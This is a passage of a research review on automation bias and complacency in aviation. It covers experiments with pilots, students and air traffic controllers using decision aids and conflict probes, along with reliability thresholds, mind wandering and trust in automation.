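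The pilots shut down the engine on the fire message alone, against their own stated judgment. In a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that the message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They held this view even though a pilot might reasonably act first and check later, since a real fire can destroy an aircraft, a four-engined one flies safely on three, and false fire warnings are rare.

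In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) describes pilots who remembered several indicators confirming an engine fire and gave these as their reason for shutting the engine down, although the simulator had shown no such confirmation. Mosier calls this phantom memory and reports it from both a 1998 experiment and a later one with crews. She suggests that experience can work against pilots, because someone who knows what an engine fire looks like tends to see the full pattern when only part of it is there. This is plausible, but the pilots' recollections cannot confirm it, since a pilot who misread the gauges during the flight would give the same account as one who never looked and filled in the gap later.

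The finding complicates aviation safety research, which relies heavily on what pilots say afterwards, because a pilot can sincerely report having checked and still have missed something.

Mosier writes that the pilots who reported feeling more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Because the pilots rated themselves, this may mean either that feeling accountable makes people check, or that people who are already careful also describe themselves as accountable.

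### What a missing comparison hides

The 1998 experiment had no group of pilots doing the same tasks without the automation, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 55 percent omission rate was due to automation bias. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) also had no control group, because the researchers chose to compare crews with one another. They tested ten highly qualified crews who were then flying the Airbus A330, a long-haul airliner that manages its fuel almost entirely by itself. On a simulated Atlantic crossing, fuel leaked at 1.5 kilograms a second, more than five tonnes an hour, while faults in the automatic fuel system obscured the leak. Crews did better when they understood the fuel system and its procedures and trusted the automation to a suitable degree. These findings are useful for training A330 pilots,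 but they don't show whether a crew managing the fuel by hand would have found the leak sooner.

The experiments that found a complacency effect relative to a manual condition used pilots with modest experience. Most experiments on airline pilots had no manual condition for comparison. The Delft experiment tested airline pilots and included a manual condition, but its autopilot never failed.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick supplied the missing baseline in 1999, but they tested 80 students instead of pilots. Skitka describes the experiment in the NASA report. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half had a computer aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The other half had only the map and the gauges. The experimenters told the aided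 students that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always right.

There were 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid handled 88 correctly, said nothing about six and gave a wrong instruction on the remaining six. On the six events where the aid stayed silent, both groups had exactly the same information on their screens. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six and unaided students missed 0.18. In other words, 59 percent detection with the aid compares with 97 percent without it. (The discussion in the NASA report gives 65 percent for the aided students, which does not fit its own average. The published article, as Aviation Today summarises it, has them missing 41 percent.)

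Unaided students missed only 3 percent of the events, so the events cannot have been hard to see. The gap of 38 percentage points is close to the gap of about 40 in the original MATB experiment, which different researchers ran with a different task. But here too, part of the gap could come from the rarity of the events that the aid missed. Unaided students had an event to find every 40 seconds, while aided students had to find one without help about every 11 minutes.

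The aided students failed to cover for the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, so blind faith in it is a poor explanation for the misses. On average, they thought it announced 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds.

Students using the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, although the instruments contradicted them. Only one student followed none. This rate cannot be compared with manual performance, because a person without an aid cannot follow its bad advice. The best available comparison for commission errors is with the same guidance presented another way, as in the checklist experiment.

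The aided students still scored higher overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. But this was only slightly better than the 88 the aid would have scored on its own. Based on the averages, the students corrected about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors, but responded incorrectly to about 5 of the 88 events where its instruction was correct.

### A second pilot

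Unlike students in a cubicle, airline pilots have the obvious protection of a colleague in the next seat. Mosier and colleagues tested professional two-person crews in 2001 and found that neither the second crew member nor training reduced automation bias. According to Skitka, however, the NASA simulation with pilots used only two-person crews and had no matching group flying alone. The conclusion about the second pilot therefore depends on comparing these crews with people in other experiments.

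A parallel experiment with 144 students did have that control. Forty-eight worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, using the same kind of task and aid as before. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch for events and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across all conditions, the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not report, or 31 percent. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals.

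Simple probability suggests that pairs should have missed fewer events than people working alone. If two people each miss 31 percent of events independently, both will miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. Pairs would then have missed about 0.6 events instead of 1.85. With 48 crews of each size, a difference that large would almost certainly have shown up, so the misses were evidently not independent. Both students had the same silent aid in front of them and something else to do. People also tend to put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three, watching a screen for brief flashes, made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

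The student experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. One group learned that they could check the aid's recommendations, another that they must check them, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those who heard only that they could check. Neither ordering students to check every recommendation nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one had a reliable effect. None of the instructions reduced omissions. Students who have just learned about commission errors can apply the lesson each time a recommendation appears, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid has missed.

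## What air traffic controllers miss when software or pilots take over separation

Air traffic controllers can lose part of their hands-on role in two ways. They may only watch traffic because pilots or software have taken over keeping aircraft apart, or they may still direct traffic but come to rely on a conflict probe or similar aid to find conflicts. These changes carry different risks, though people often treat them as one. A controller who only watches no longer decides where any aircraft goes, while a controller with an aid still makes those decisions but may miss a conflict that the aid does not flag.

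Unlike most experiments on airline pilots, several of the experiments on controllers also included a condition in which the same qualified people did the job themselves.

### Controllers who only watch

In the 1990s, US aviation planners proposed a system called Free Flight. Pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed in real time, and would be mainly responsible for staying clear of other aircraft. Controllers would manage the flow of traffic and intervene only if two aircraft came closer than a set distance.

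Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested this monitoring role in 2001 with 18 controllers in a simulator. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a set of notes on the experiment and the source of the details here, gives the number of controllers as 14. Each controller worked with moderate traffic (an average of 11 aircraft) and heavy traffic (17), both as an active controller and as a monitor. The researchers reused the same traffic in both roles, but rotated the sector and changed the call signs. Active controllers had to find potential conflicts and resolve them by instructing pilots. Monitors only clicked a button when they saw a potential conflict.

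Controllers missed 65 percent of the potential conflicts in heavy traffic and 15 percent in moderate traffic, with no significant difference between active controllers and monitors. The experiment is evidence that monitors notice conflicts later, but not that they miss more of them. Active controllers reported conflicts an average of 251 seconds ahead, and monitors 197 seconds ahead. The delay came entirely from heavy traffic, where monitors were almost two minutes later than active controllers. Given the overall averages, monitors must have been about ten seconds earlier in moderate traffic.

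A two-minute delay matters because a short-range conflict alert gives only about two minutes of warning. But the estimate is uncertain. If the researchers timed only the conflicts that controllers detected, the average for heavy traffic is based on only about a third of those that occurred. The controllers were also new to airspace without fixed routes, so practice might have reduced the delay.

Monitors may also have had less reason to report a conflict early. An active controller who spots a conflict early can solve it with a small change of course, while a monitor in this experiment gained nothing by clicking sooner. Under real Free Flight, a controller would have a reason to wait, because the pilots might solve the problem themselves. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this management by exception. They see a dilemma in deciding when to step in, because acting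 early restricts pilots over a conflict that might never have happened, while acting late leaves little time. However, a habit of waiting should have delayed reports in moderate traffic too, and it did not, so something about heavy traffic made monitoring harder.

### What monitors know about the traffic

*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) measured how well controllers kept track of traffic, rather than how many conflicts they caught. The 16 controllers came from 12 centres across the United States and had been fully qualified for an average of nine years. Each worked four half-hour scenarios, two controlling traffic and two monitoring it. An aircraft entered the sector every minute in the busy scenarios and every two minutes in the quiet ones. For the monitoring scenarios, the researchers replayed traffic that an expert had directed,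 so the aircraft seemed to avoid one another without help.

About every five minutes, an experimenter phoned the controller and asked a question about the traffic. The questions were about either the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, or the future, such as which would reach a certain point first. The radar picture stayed on, so controllers never had to answer from memory. The time they took to answer measured their situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next.

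Controllers took about twice as long to answer questions about the present when monitoring busy traffic as in any of the other three scenarios. Busy traffic did not slow their answers when they were in active control. This fits the 2001 experiment, in which monitoring also hurt performance only in heavy traffic.

Overwork does not explain why the monitors were slow. They rated their workload lower than active controllers did, and in busy traffic they picked up the telephone sooner. Time on watch cannot fully explain the slowness either. A vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare signals over time on watch, can appear within half an hour, but monitors responded quickly in the quiet scenarios, which lasted just as long.

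At the end of each scenario, the controllers saw the final positions of the aircraft without their labels and had to put each label back. They placed more labels correctly after controlling the traffic than after monitoring it. Metzger and Parasuraman found a similar but marginal difference in memory for altitudes, with 17 percent correct after active control and 6 percent after monitoring.

Monitors answered questions about the future as quickly as active controllers did, in both busy and quiet traffic. This is harder to explain, because a controller who has lost track of where aircraft are now should also struggle to say which will reach a point first. Perhaps both groups had to look back at the screen to work out the answers, so active controllers had no advantage.

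The statistics also make the slowdown look more certain than it is. Willems and Truitt appear to have treated each controller's three answers to one type of question as if they came from three different people, so 16 controllers were counted as 48 independent observations. The effect is large and may well hold up under a stricter analysis, but its true margin of error is wider than the published one.

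After each scenario, the controllers rated their overall awareness and their awareness of current positions, future positions and possible losses of separation. None of the four ratings differed significantly between controlling and monitoring. Willems and Truitt concluded that monitoring may give controllers a false feeling that they have the picture. If so, controllers would have no cue to look harder or ask for help. But their conclusion is weaker than the one about slower answers. A combined test of the four ratings showed a difference between the two roles in busy traffic, and a modest drop in any single rating could easily go undetected in a sample of 16.

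Controllers do not always perform worse when they have less to do. Willems and Truitt cite a series of 1990s experiments in which researchers took away the paper flight progress strips that controllers normally mark by hand. The controllers' thinking held up or improved. But marking strips is largely clerical, and controllers without them still decide where the aircraft go.

### Controllers with an aid that can fail

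Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, come closest to repeating the original MATB comparison with licensed experts. They gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft, again in simulated Free Flight. In one experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and with less mental effort than without it. In the other the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

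This is a complacency effect in professionals doing their own job. The pilots had authority over separation whether or not the controller had the aid, so the controllers' loss of that authority cannot explain the difference.

Each controller had only one conflict on which to succeed or fail, so the experiment is much better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. The base-rate objection to the MATB results also applies here, because controllers with the aid only occasionally had an unflagged conflict to find themselves.

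Aids work most of the time, so the benefit that Metzger and Parasuraman found with a reliable aid matters. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, found that even this benefit can be mixed. Sixteen controllers directed traffic with one of three kinds of support: paper strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a full conflict probe that also let them try out a new route before issuing it. With more automation, expert observers rated performance about the same or better, but the controllers had lower situation awareness and a higher workload.

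Part of the reason may be how two controllers share a sector. The radar controller talks to the aircraft, while the data controller plans ahead and helps the radar controller. With more automation, data controllers looked less at the radar screen and more at the new tool. In heavy traffic they shifted back towards the radar, because the radar controller needed help. Willems and Heiney thought the tool upset the balance between the two positions, at least in heavy traffic. But the controllers had never used the tool before the laboratory study, and some of the extra work and lost awareness may have come from learning it.

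Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to future air traffic management*, tested certified controllers with aids that made different kinds of error. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a review for the Federal Aviation Administration, converted their results into a common measure called Cohen's d:

d = (average performance with the aid − average performance without it) / standard deviation.

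One aid flagged two-thirds of the conflicts and gave no false alarms, but it made almost no difference to performance (d = 0.07, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large). The other flagged every conflict, though a quarter of its alerts were false, and it produced a moderate, statistically significant improvement (d = 0.49).

The aid that missed some conflicts gave controllers almost no overall benefit. An aid that finds two-thirds of the conflicts should help somewhat if controllers keep searching as they did before, so the result suggests that they lost about as much on the conflicts it missed as they gained on those it flagged. Alternatively, the flagged conflicts may have been so obvious that controllers would have found them anyway.

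The comparison also suggests that missed conflicts were worse for these controllers than false alarms were. That may not hold for a real conflict probe, where far more than one alert in four is false.

Controllers may also ignore an aid, which limits both the harm from its failures and the benefit from its successes. According to Rein and colleagues, the conflict probe then in use in the United States showed its warnings only at the data controller's position, where someone working a busy sector alone was likely to look rarely or never. Zingale, Willems and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management (SepMan 2)*, tested other places and formats for the warnings with 18 controllers, 12 of them retired, in heavy traffic. Radar controllers looked at a larger share of the warnings when their screen showed only the most urgent. But performance, efficiency and safety did not differ significantly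 between the arrangements. Because the study compared ways of displaying warnings, this result doesn't show whether controllers would catch a conflict that the probe failed to report.

### How reliable an aid has to be

Anyone buying such a system needs to know how many errors it can make before controllers would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon put this threshold at about 70 percent reliability by combining experiments on many kinds of automation. They included only experiments in which people could see the raw information themselves, some worked without the aid, and everyone knew it could be wrong. Sixteen studies met these conditions, by Rein and colleagues' count, and supplied 35 comparisons. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison as 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few extreme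 cases scored 2 or −2. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

This scoring throws away a lot of information. A trivial difference in a large experiment can be significant and score 1, while a big difference in a small experiment scores 0. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with Cohen's d, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies. They left out the 1993 MATB experiments because the manual condition was not comparable enough with the automated ones. Their line was

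d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which reaches zero at about 65 percent.

The two thresholds are close, but the newer one has a much wider confidence interval, from 39 to 72 percent. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because Rein and colleagues resampled the 34 comparisons one at a time, as if they were independent, although several often came from the same experiment. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

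Near the threshold, the results depend heavily on the task. At 60 percent reliability, students flying a simulated aircraft did much worse with an aid on some measures, with a d as low as −2.37. At 67 percent, people searching an artificial display did far better with one, with a d of up to 3.23. A seven-point gain in reliability cannot plausibly explain so large a difference. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did any harm, and without them the data show no threshold. Both came from one research group using similar flight tasks.

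The evidence for the 65 percent figure is even weaker for controllers, because only one of the 12 studies, by Rovira and Parasuraman, tested them on air traffic control. Rein and colleagues suspected that experts might need a better aid than novices. Most of the other experiments tested beginners, who had plenty of room to improve. Controllers already find most conflicts, so an aid can improve their performance only a little and has more room to make it worse.

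The break-even formula from the MATB results supports this. Suppose that controllers find 95 percent of conflicts by hand but only 60 percent of those that an aid fails to flag. The aid then has to flag (0.95 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 88 percent, of all conflicts before the controller and aid together do better than the controller alone. These figures are invented, but in general, the better people are without an aid, the more reliable the aid has to be.

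### Whether to count correct silences

In the break-even formula, reliability means the share of conflicts that the aid flags. Wickens and Dixon, and Rein and colleagues after them, used the share of all events that the aid gets right, including the harmless ones about which it correctly says nothing:

reliability = (hits + correct silences) / (hits + correct silences + misses + false alarms).

The difference is large for rare events such as conflicts. The imaginary conflict alert in the first section of this report was correct for 900 of 1,000 pairs of aircraft, which makes it 90 percent reliable. But 891 of those 900 were harmless pairs on which it stayed silent. Without those correct silences, it was right in 9 of 109 cases, or 8 percent.

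Rein and colleagues calculated both figures for a real conflict probe in engineering tests on recorded traffic from the Washington and Chicago control centres. Controllers had already resolved most of the real conflicts in the Washington recordings, so the engineers created new ones by shifting some aircraft in time. They compared the existing probe with modified versions. The table shows the best result in each group.

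| Traffic and version of the probe | Reliability counting correct silences | Reliability ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, existing | 92% | 10% |
| Washington, modified | 96% | 19% |
| Chicago, existing | 88% | 12% |
| Chicago, modified | 95% | 24% |

Every version is far above 65 percent when correct silences are included, and below the bottom of the confidence interval when they are not. The experiments behind the threshold do not show which column to use, because only some of them counted correct silences.

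For a controller, it makes little sense to count every pair of aircraft the probe correctly ignores in its favor, or to count none of them. The Washington tests counted any two aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, which produced about 17,000 encounters. Few controllers would worry about a pair 24 miles apart, so not flagging it should count little in the probe's favor. Not flagging two aircraft that pass at seven miles should count for something, since a controller might otherwise have spent time checking them.

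The figures for the modified Washington version imply about 21 correct silences for each event of any other kind. The probe needs credit for only about 1.3 of those 21, or one in sixteen, to reach the 65 percent required to pass. Whether it passes therefore depends almost entirely on how close two aircraft must come before a correct silence counts as useful, and Rein and colleagues wanted working controllers to help decide that.

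Overall reliability also does not show which kind of error the probe makes. At best, the modified versions flagged 91 percent of conflicts in good time in the Washington tests and 99 percent in the Chicago tests. Most of the misses in the Washington tests were late warnings, which the engineers counted as misses, and the probe almost never missed a conflict completely. Its most common error was the false alarm. The modified Washington version gave about four for every real conflict, and the existing version gave about nine. A controller using such a probe would constantly practice dismissing its warnings but almost never practice finding a conflict it had missed.

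## How attention moves away from the automated task

In the MATB, people caught nearly every failure when watching the gauges was their only task, but missed many when they also had to track a target and manage fuel. The most common explanation of such complacency is that people have limited attention, and manual tasks compete for it because they go wrong as soon as they are neglected. An automated task carries on unattended, so it seems to need less attention. People then check it less often and miss the failures that happen between checks.

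### Evidence for each step

If manual tasks compete with monitoring, people who have no manual tasks should monitor well. The MATB participants who had only the gauges to watch did so, as did Thackray and Touchstone's students. The argument fits air traffic controllers less well, because Metzger and Parasuraman's monitors reported conflicts later than active controllers did in heavy traffic, even though the monitors had hardly any manual work.

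If people give an automated task less attention because it seems to need less, they should neglect it most when it looks most dependable. The difference between the constant-reliability and variable-reliability groups in the MATB supports this, but the experimenters had told both groups to concentrate on tracking and fuel, so participants did not have to decide for themselves that the gauges needed less attention.

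Researchers have tracked eye movements to test whether people check an automated task less. In Onnasch and colleagues' study, students with the most reliable alarms looked less at the gauges and more at the tracking task. In Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 experiment, the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often with the aid than without it.

In the 1993 experiment, the constant-reliability group was no better at the manual tasks, tracking and fuel management, than the variable-reliability group. Shifting attention from the gauges to these tasks should improve performance on them, but the benefit may not have appeared in the scores, since beyond some point extra attention does little to improve joystick control. Alternatively, participants may have attended to neither task and been thinking about something else.

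### Looking without taking in

A person can miss a displaced pointer by not looking at it, or by looking at it without taking it in. A better screen layout should help with the first problem but may do nothing for the second.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found that moving the gauges to the middle of the screen did not remove the complacency effect. Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, later placed the gauges on top of the tracking task. The effect remained even though anyone keeping the target centred also had the gauges in view.

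This result is hard to explain if complacency depends only on where people look. It suggests that participants could attend to the moving target and ignore the pointers drawn over it. The test is imperfect because human vision is sharp only near the point of gaze, so someone following the target could have had all four gauges in view without seeing any of them clearly. Even so, participants still missed failures when glancing at a pointer took almost no effort.

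People in other settings can also look at something without seeing it. Strayer and Johnston found this in 2001 among drivers in a simulator who were busy with a phone conversation. In simulations of a space station's life-support system, some people opened every reading that contradicted an aid's diagnosis and accepted the diagnosis anyway. An eye tracker would have recorded these people as checking. Gaze records can therefore show that someone did not look, but frequent looking does not prove that the person was monitoring.

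### Time on watch

The vigilance decrement was found before complacency and might seem to explain it. The classic evidence comes from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had servicemen watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small jumps, one each second. The pointer jumped double the usual distance twelve times in each half-hour, and the men had to press a key when it did. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 percent in each of the next three.

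Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the decline. One theory is that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than a person can replenish them. Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that this explains the decline poorly and that people's attention instead drifts to their own thoughts. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) defended the depletion theory in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*. They objected that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked crucial findings from 70 years of vigilance research and used the term "task engagement" in an unusual sense.

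The vigilance decrement can explain only part of the complacency effect, whichever theory is right. Participants in the 1993 experiment seem to have done the manual task first, while they were fresh, so some of the 40-point gap may be ordinary decline over time. But Mackworth's men got worse by only about 12 points on a far more tedious task. The decrement also cannot explain why the constant-reliability group did so much worse than the variable-reliability group, since both had been on watch equally long.

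The vigilance decrement is also worst when people have nothing to do except watch, yet in the MATB these people did best. Their sessions were short, though, and the signals were easy. A displaced pointer stayed displaced for up to ten seconds, while a double jump on Mackworth's clock was over at once. People who watched only gauges for several hours might well start to miss failures too. Thackray and Touchstone's students did begin to miss conflicts towards the end, and they declined about equally with and without the computer aid, so the vigilance decrement seems to add to the misses on long watches whether or not the task is automated.

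### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Airlines have long promoted cockpit automation as a way to give pilots time to think ahead. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) tested whether pilots use the time that way. Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging about 11,000 flying hours, flew a simulated arrival into New York. They had to cross two points on the route at assigned altitudes, one of them also at an assigned speed. Every two minutes an experimenter interrupted to ask what they were thinking about. Pilots answered "1" for the task at hand, "2" for something else about the flight, such as the approach they might get later, and "3" for something unrelated, such as dinner.

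The pilots could choose between two levels of automation. At the higher level, the flight management computer planned and flew the whole descent. At the lower level, the computer still steered the aircraft along the route, but the pilot worked out when to descend and set each altitude. The table breaks down the 144 answers in three ways.

| Situation (number of answers) | Task at hand | Other thoughts about the flight | Unrelated thoughts |
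|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation (24) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation (120) | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing the assigned altitude or speed (28) | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting it (116) | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation's controls (43) | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating them (101) | 24% | 52% | 25% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the task at hand and more about the rest of the flight. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels of automation. On these figures, the attention that automation freed went to planning, as its designers had hoped. However, only 24 answers came from the lower level, and five of those were unrelated thoughts, so the true share of unrelated thoughts at that level could be from about 7 to 42 percent. Pilots may also have chosen the lower level when they expected changes from air traffic control and already had more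 on their minds. Nobody flew by hand, so the experiment compares only levels of automation, not automatic with manual control.

Pilots' unrelated thoughts depended more on how the flight was going. Such thoughts were three times as common when pilots were meeting their targets as when they were missing them, and almost disappeared when pilots were pressing buttons. Casner and Schooler warned that removing the remaining faults from cockpit automation might simply lead pilots to have more unrelated thoughts.

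The experiment did not measure whether pilots missed any failures. Planning the approach is a good use of a pilot's time, but a pilot absorbed in it can miss a failing descent just as easily as one thinking about dinner. The attention account of complacency requires only that attention leaves the automated task. Where it goes matters more for choosing a remedy, because a procedure that stopped pilots from daydreaming would not stop them from being absorbed in planning.

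### Interrupted pilots and idle pilots

A second experiment measured monitoring directly. In an airline cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors and must call out when the aircraft approaches an assigned altitude. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, counted how many of these callouts 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots made in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours and knew that an experimenter was sitting behind them. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made all nine callouts.

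A missed callout differs from a missed automation failure because the aircraft was usually doing what it should, and the pilot had to remember to speak at the right moment. Still, pilots must watch the altitude to make the callout, and airline training departments treat callouts as a sign of how well a pilot monitors.

The pilots got no worse over time, although each flight segment lasted only about 16 minutes. They rarely had the chance to stare at the instruments for long. In 22 percent of spot checks they were talking or operating equipment. They made 82 percent of the callouts due when they were only monitoring, but 42 percent of those due when they were busy with something else. The MATB experiments found the same competition for attention, but the pilots here were very experienced and were doing part of their normal job.

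The pilots did not seem to time their other work to avoid callouts. They were busy at 19 percent of the moments when a callout was due, close to the 22 percent for the whole flight. Casner and Schooler suggested that the pilots may have been unable to postpone requests from other people, or may have overestimated their ability to do two things at once.

When nothing interrupted the pilots, their thoughts often wandered. They reported unrelated thoughts in 43 percent of the checks made while they were only monitoring, compared with 10 percent while they were busy. The link between these thoughts and missed callouts depended on the phase of flight:

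| What the pilot was thinking about just after the callout was due | Callouts made during arrival | Callouts made during approach |
|---|---|---|
| The flight | 91% | 70% |
| Something unrelated | 68% | 92% |

During the arrival, pilots nearly always had another altitude coming up. During the approach, they had to wait for instructions from air traffic control, and they had 32 of their 38 unrelated thoughts during these waits. Casner and Schooler concluded that pilots often know when their minds are wandering and save unrelated thoughts for convenient times, but that their minds wander even when there is no convenient time.

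This is plausible, but it rests on answers that pilots gave up to two minutes after each callout. Answers given just before a callout did not predict whether the pilot would make the callout. Head and Helton have argued that people who notice a mistake may then report that their minds had wandered, in which case the mistake causes the report. The approach figures also come from only 36 callouts.

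Casner and Schooler linked 23 of the 35 missed callouts to interruptions, wandering thoughts or both, and left 12 unexplained. These distractions probably caused fewer than 23 of the misses. Pilots missed 15 of the 26 callouts that came when they were busy, but they also missed 18 percent of callouts when they were not busy. At that rate they would have missed about five of the 26 anyway, so interruptions account for about ten of the 15 misses.

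Automation made no clear difference to how often monitoring pilots' minds wandered. The rates were 33 and 37 percent of checks when their colleague was flying by hand or using the highest level of automation, but the paper's counts and percentages disagree about which rate belongs to which condition. Being the monitoring pilot may have mattered more. With the automation on, both pilots are in effect watching it, yet pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 21 percent of checks when flying and 41 percent when monitoring. The 41 percent conflicts with the paper's own count for monitoring pilots with the automation on, which is 34 out of 102, or 33 percent. Using that count shrinks the gap from about 20 points to about 12.

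The same 16 pilots also flew segments by hand, and Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) reported the results in a separate paper on manual flying skills. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, but they had more trouble with the mental work of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on this mental work was associated with how often their minds wandered when the automation was on. Mind wandering may have reduced their practice at following the flight, or the pilots who were worse at following it may have drifted off more easily.

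### Longer sessions

Automation may need more than sixteen minutes to affect people's thoughts. In *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) tested six volunteers from ONERA, a French aerospace laboratory, in 45-minute sessions. The volunteers watched a drone on a radar screen, which met an obstacle about every 45 seconds. In the manual session, the volunteer chose whether to steer it left or right. In the automated session, the system chose and the volunteer clicked to acknowledge each manoeuvre, so both sessions involved the same number of clicks. About every two minutes, the volunteers reported what they were thinking about.

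In the first half of the session, the median share of unrelated thoughts was 40 percent in both conditions. In the second half, it stayed at 40 percent under manual control but rose to 80 percent under automation. Gouraud and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.002 for this difference, but with six people, each compared with themselves, their test cannot produce a value below about 0.03. They must have counted each ten-minute block as a separate observation, which makes a very small experiment look more conclusive than it was.

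In *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) repeated the experiment with a larger group of 17 volunteers from the same laboratory. Unrelated thoughts again became more common under automation from about the third ten-minute block, and did not increase significantly under manual control. This time the analysis treated each person as one case, and the overall effect of automation had a p-value of 0.003. An ordinary vigilance decrement should have appeared in both sessions, since they were equally long and repetitive. However, the volunteers found the automated session less demanding, so an equally undemanding manual task might have let their minds wander as much.

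Gouraud and colleagues suggest that the volunteers needed about twenty minutes to learn that the system could work without them. Experienced pilots already know this about an autopilot, which would explain why the minds of the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study wandered from the start of each segment. If so, novices may be more attentive than experts at first, and experiments with novices would underestimate how much professionals' minds wander. But the two groups differed in age, task and training as well as experience, and nobody has compared pilots and novices on this in the same experiment.

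The volunteers' pupils were slightly narrower during unrelated thoughts (4.90 millimetres on average, compared with 5.05), which some researchers take as a sign that the brain is processing less of what the eyes see. But the volunteers moved their eyes as often as before and rested them on each point for about as long, so an observer could not have told from their eye movements alone when their minds were elsewhere.

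Neither experiment tested whether mind wandering made the volunteers miss failures, since the automation failed only once in each automated session. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) used many more failures. Sixteen laboratory volunteers, all new to the task, supervised the drone in two 50-minute sessions. The automation chose the wrong side at 27 of 67 obstacles in one session and at five in the other.

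The volunteers had unrelated thoughts about equally often with both systems, even though they noticed that one failed less and trusted it more. If people let their minds wander because the automation seems not to need them, they should have done so more with the more reliable system. Unrelated thoughts rose from 30 percent of answers in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last ten, so time spent supervising apparently mattered more than reliability, at least for novices over 50 minutes.

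The volunteers also caught most of the failures, although their minds wandered for a third or more of the session. They detected 87 percent of the errors in the session with 27 and 92 percent in the session with five. (The paper assigns these results to the wrong sessions, as is clear from the number of errors in each.) An orange circle appeared on the screen when the drone came too close to an obstacle, and the volunteers had up to 15 seconds to respond. The MATB gave no such warning when its routine missed a malfunction, so only the displaced pointer could draw a participant's attention back.

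## Trust, and how reliable performance builds it

People look away from the automation to attend to other tasks. The oldest explanation for why they feel able to do so is that they have come to trust it. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, quote a report from an airliner whose crew had to descend from 37,000 feet and cross a certain point at 24,000. The captain entered a new cruising speed in the flight management computer, which erased the altitude restriction. Neither pilot had the page listing restrictions open, and the aircraft crossed the point 1,000 feet too high. The captain blamed the crew's confidence that the aircraft would meet any restriction they had programmed.

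According to the trust account, people trust automation more when it performs faultlessly, and they check it less as their trust grows. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they count another success and trust it even more. A failure should break this loop, but only if they notice it.

In the 1993 MATB experiment, participants got no sign that they had missed a malfunction. When the automated routine caught nine of 16 malfunctions, a participant who spotted a third of the other seven would have seen about nine successes and two failures, and might have put the routine's reliability at 80 percent when it was 56. Automation therefore appears more reliable to people who monitor it less. People do not always overrate it, though. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid.

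### Whether success raises trust

John Lee and Neville Moray studied trust with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where operators could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. In Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which Moray supervised, trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually, and even a brief fault affected it over several trials.

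*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 88 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. An aid diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair if the student approved. Students who saw only correct diagnoses trusted the aid more and more over the first three half-hour blocks. In another group, one wrong diagnosis at the start reduced trust sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it.

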